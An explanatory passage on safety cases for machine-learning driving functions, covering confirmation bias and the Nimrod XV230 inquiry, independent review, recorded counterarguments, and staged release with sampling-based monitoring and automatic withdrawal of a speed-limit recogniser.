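People who write a safety case want to show that a system is safe, so they may look mainly for favourable evidence and interpret doubtful results generously, a tendency called confirmation bias. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

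A long case can also hide weak evidence. A reader of the pedestrian detector's 34 items could easily overlook that the 93 percent requirement came from an example. In a case for cruise control, hundreds of pages about the neural network might distract from one sentence assuming that drivers correct 99 of every 100 serious errors. If that assumption is wrong, strong evidence in the rest of the case does not make up for it.

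Existing methods give reviewers little guidance on how much evidence is enough. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), safety specialists have described processes and argument structures without defining detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine-learning researchers have improved individual measures without showing that these lead to acceptable safety. A safety case can therefore have every required part but lack enough evidence to convince a reviewer.

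Independent review is the usual remedy. AMLAS requires the people who verify a network to be sufficiently independent of its developers, and more independent when errors are more dangerous. For the pedestrian detector, one company led the training and another led the testing, but the people who inspected the requirements all came from organisations that had taken part in the project. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, a firm that the inquiry criticised for failing to do its job properly. A carmaker should give reviewers access to the raw results and enough time to repeat the important calculations, and should not let their payment depend on a favourable verdict.

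Another remedy is to write down the strongest arguments against each claim and try to confirm them. For the claim about safeguards, the team could look for places where the camera and the map share an error. If the team cannot resolve a doubt, it should keep that doubt in the published argument, next to the claim. This makes bad news harder to ignore, but it covers only the doubts that someone has thought of. Borg and colleagues reduced this problem by having reviewers inspect each document on their own before meeting. The team then used the overlap between the reviewers' lists of problems to estimate how much correction work remained, much as investigators can use two lists of road errors to estimate how many nobody has recorded.

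### Staged release and withdrawal

A safety case that was right at approval can become wrong later, for instance because a country changes its signs, cameras wear out or an update introduces a fault. The carmaker therefore needs to link each important claim to a measurement and decide in advance which result would refute it.

Suppose that staff compare 15,000 randomly chosen readings a month with the real speed limits. If cruise control acts on a wrong limit for one sign in 5,000, they will find three errors in an average month. The carmaker could withdraw the function if they find seven or more. With a system that just meets the target, this would happen by chance in about 3 percent of months. If the error rate doubled, the check would detect the change in only 39 percent of months, so detection could easily take several months. A tenfold increase would produce about 30 errors a month and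 be obvious at once. To detect smaller changes quickly, the carmaker has to check more readings.

The sample must be random, because complaints and interventions reveal only the errors that drivers notice. Staff should also check school zones separately.

Releasing the function in stages limits the harm if the safety case is wrong. The carmaker can first run the recogniser in customers' cars without letting it control their speed, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. It can then activate the function in 1,000 cars, and later in all of them. Suppose cruise control acts on a wrong limit for 2 percent of signs instead of 0.02 percent. At 20 signs per car per day, 1,000 cars would act on 400 wrong limits a day, while a million cars would act on 400,000. Staff would find about 300 errors in their first sample of 15,000 readings, before the other 999,000 cars had the function.

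Before each stage, the carmaker should write down how many signs staff must check, how many errors are allowed, and who can stop the release. Carlton and Eshete propose that senior management approve any decision to take a system out of use, but this lets people who also have to meet sales targets make the final decision. It would be safer to switch the function off automatically when a check fails, and to require management's approval and a revised safety case before switching it on again. Drivers would lose little while it is off, because they could still set the speed themselves.
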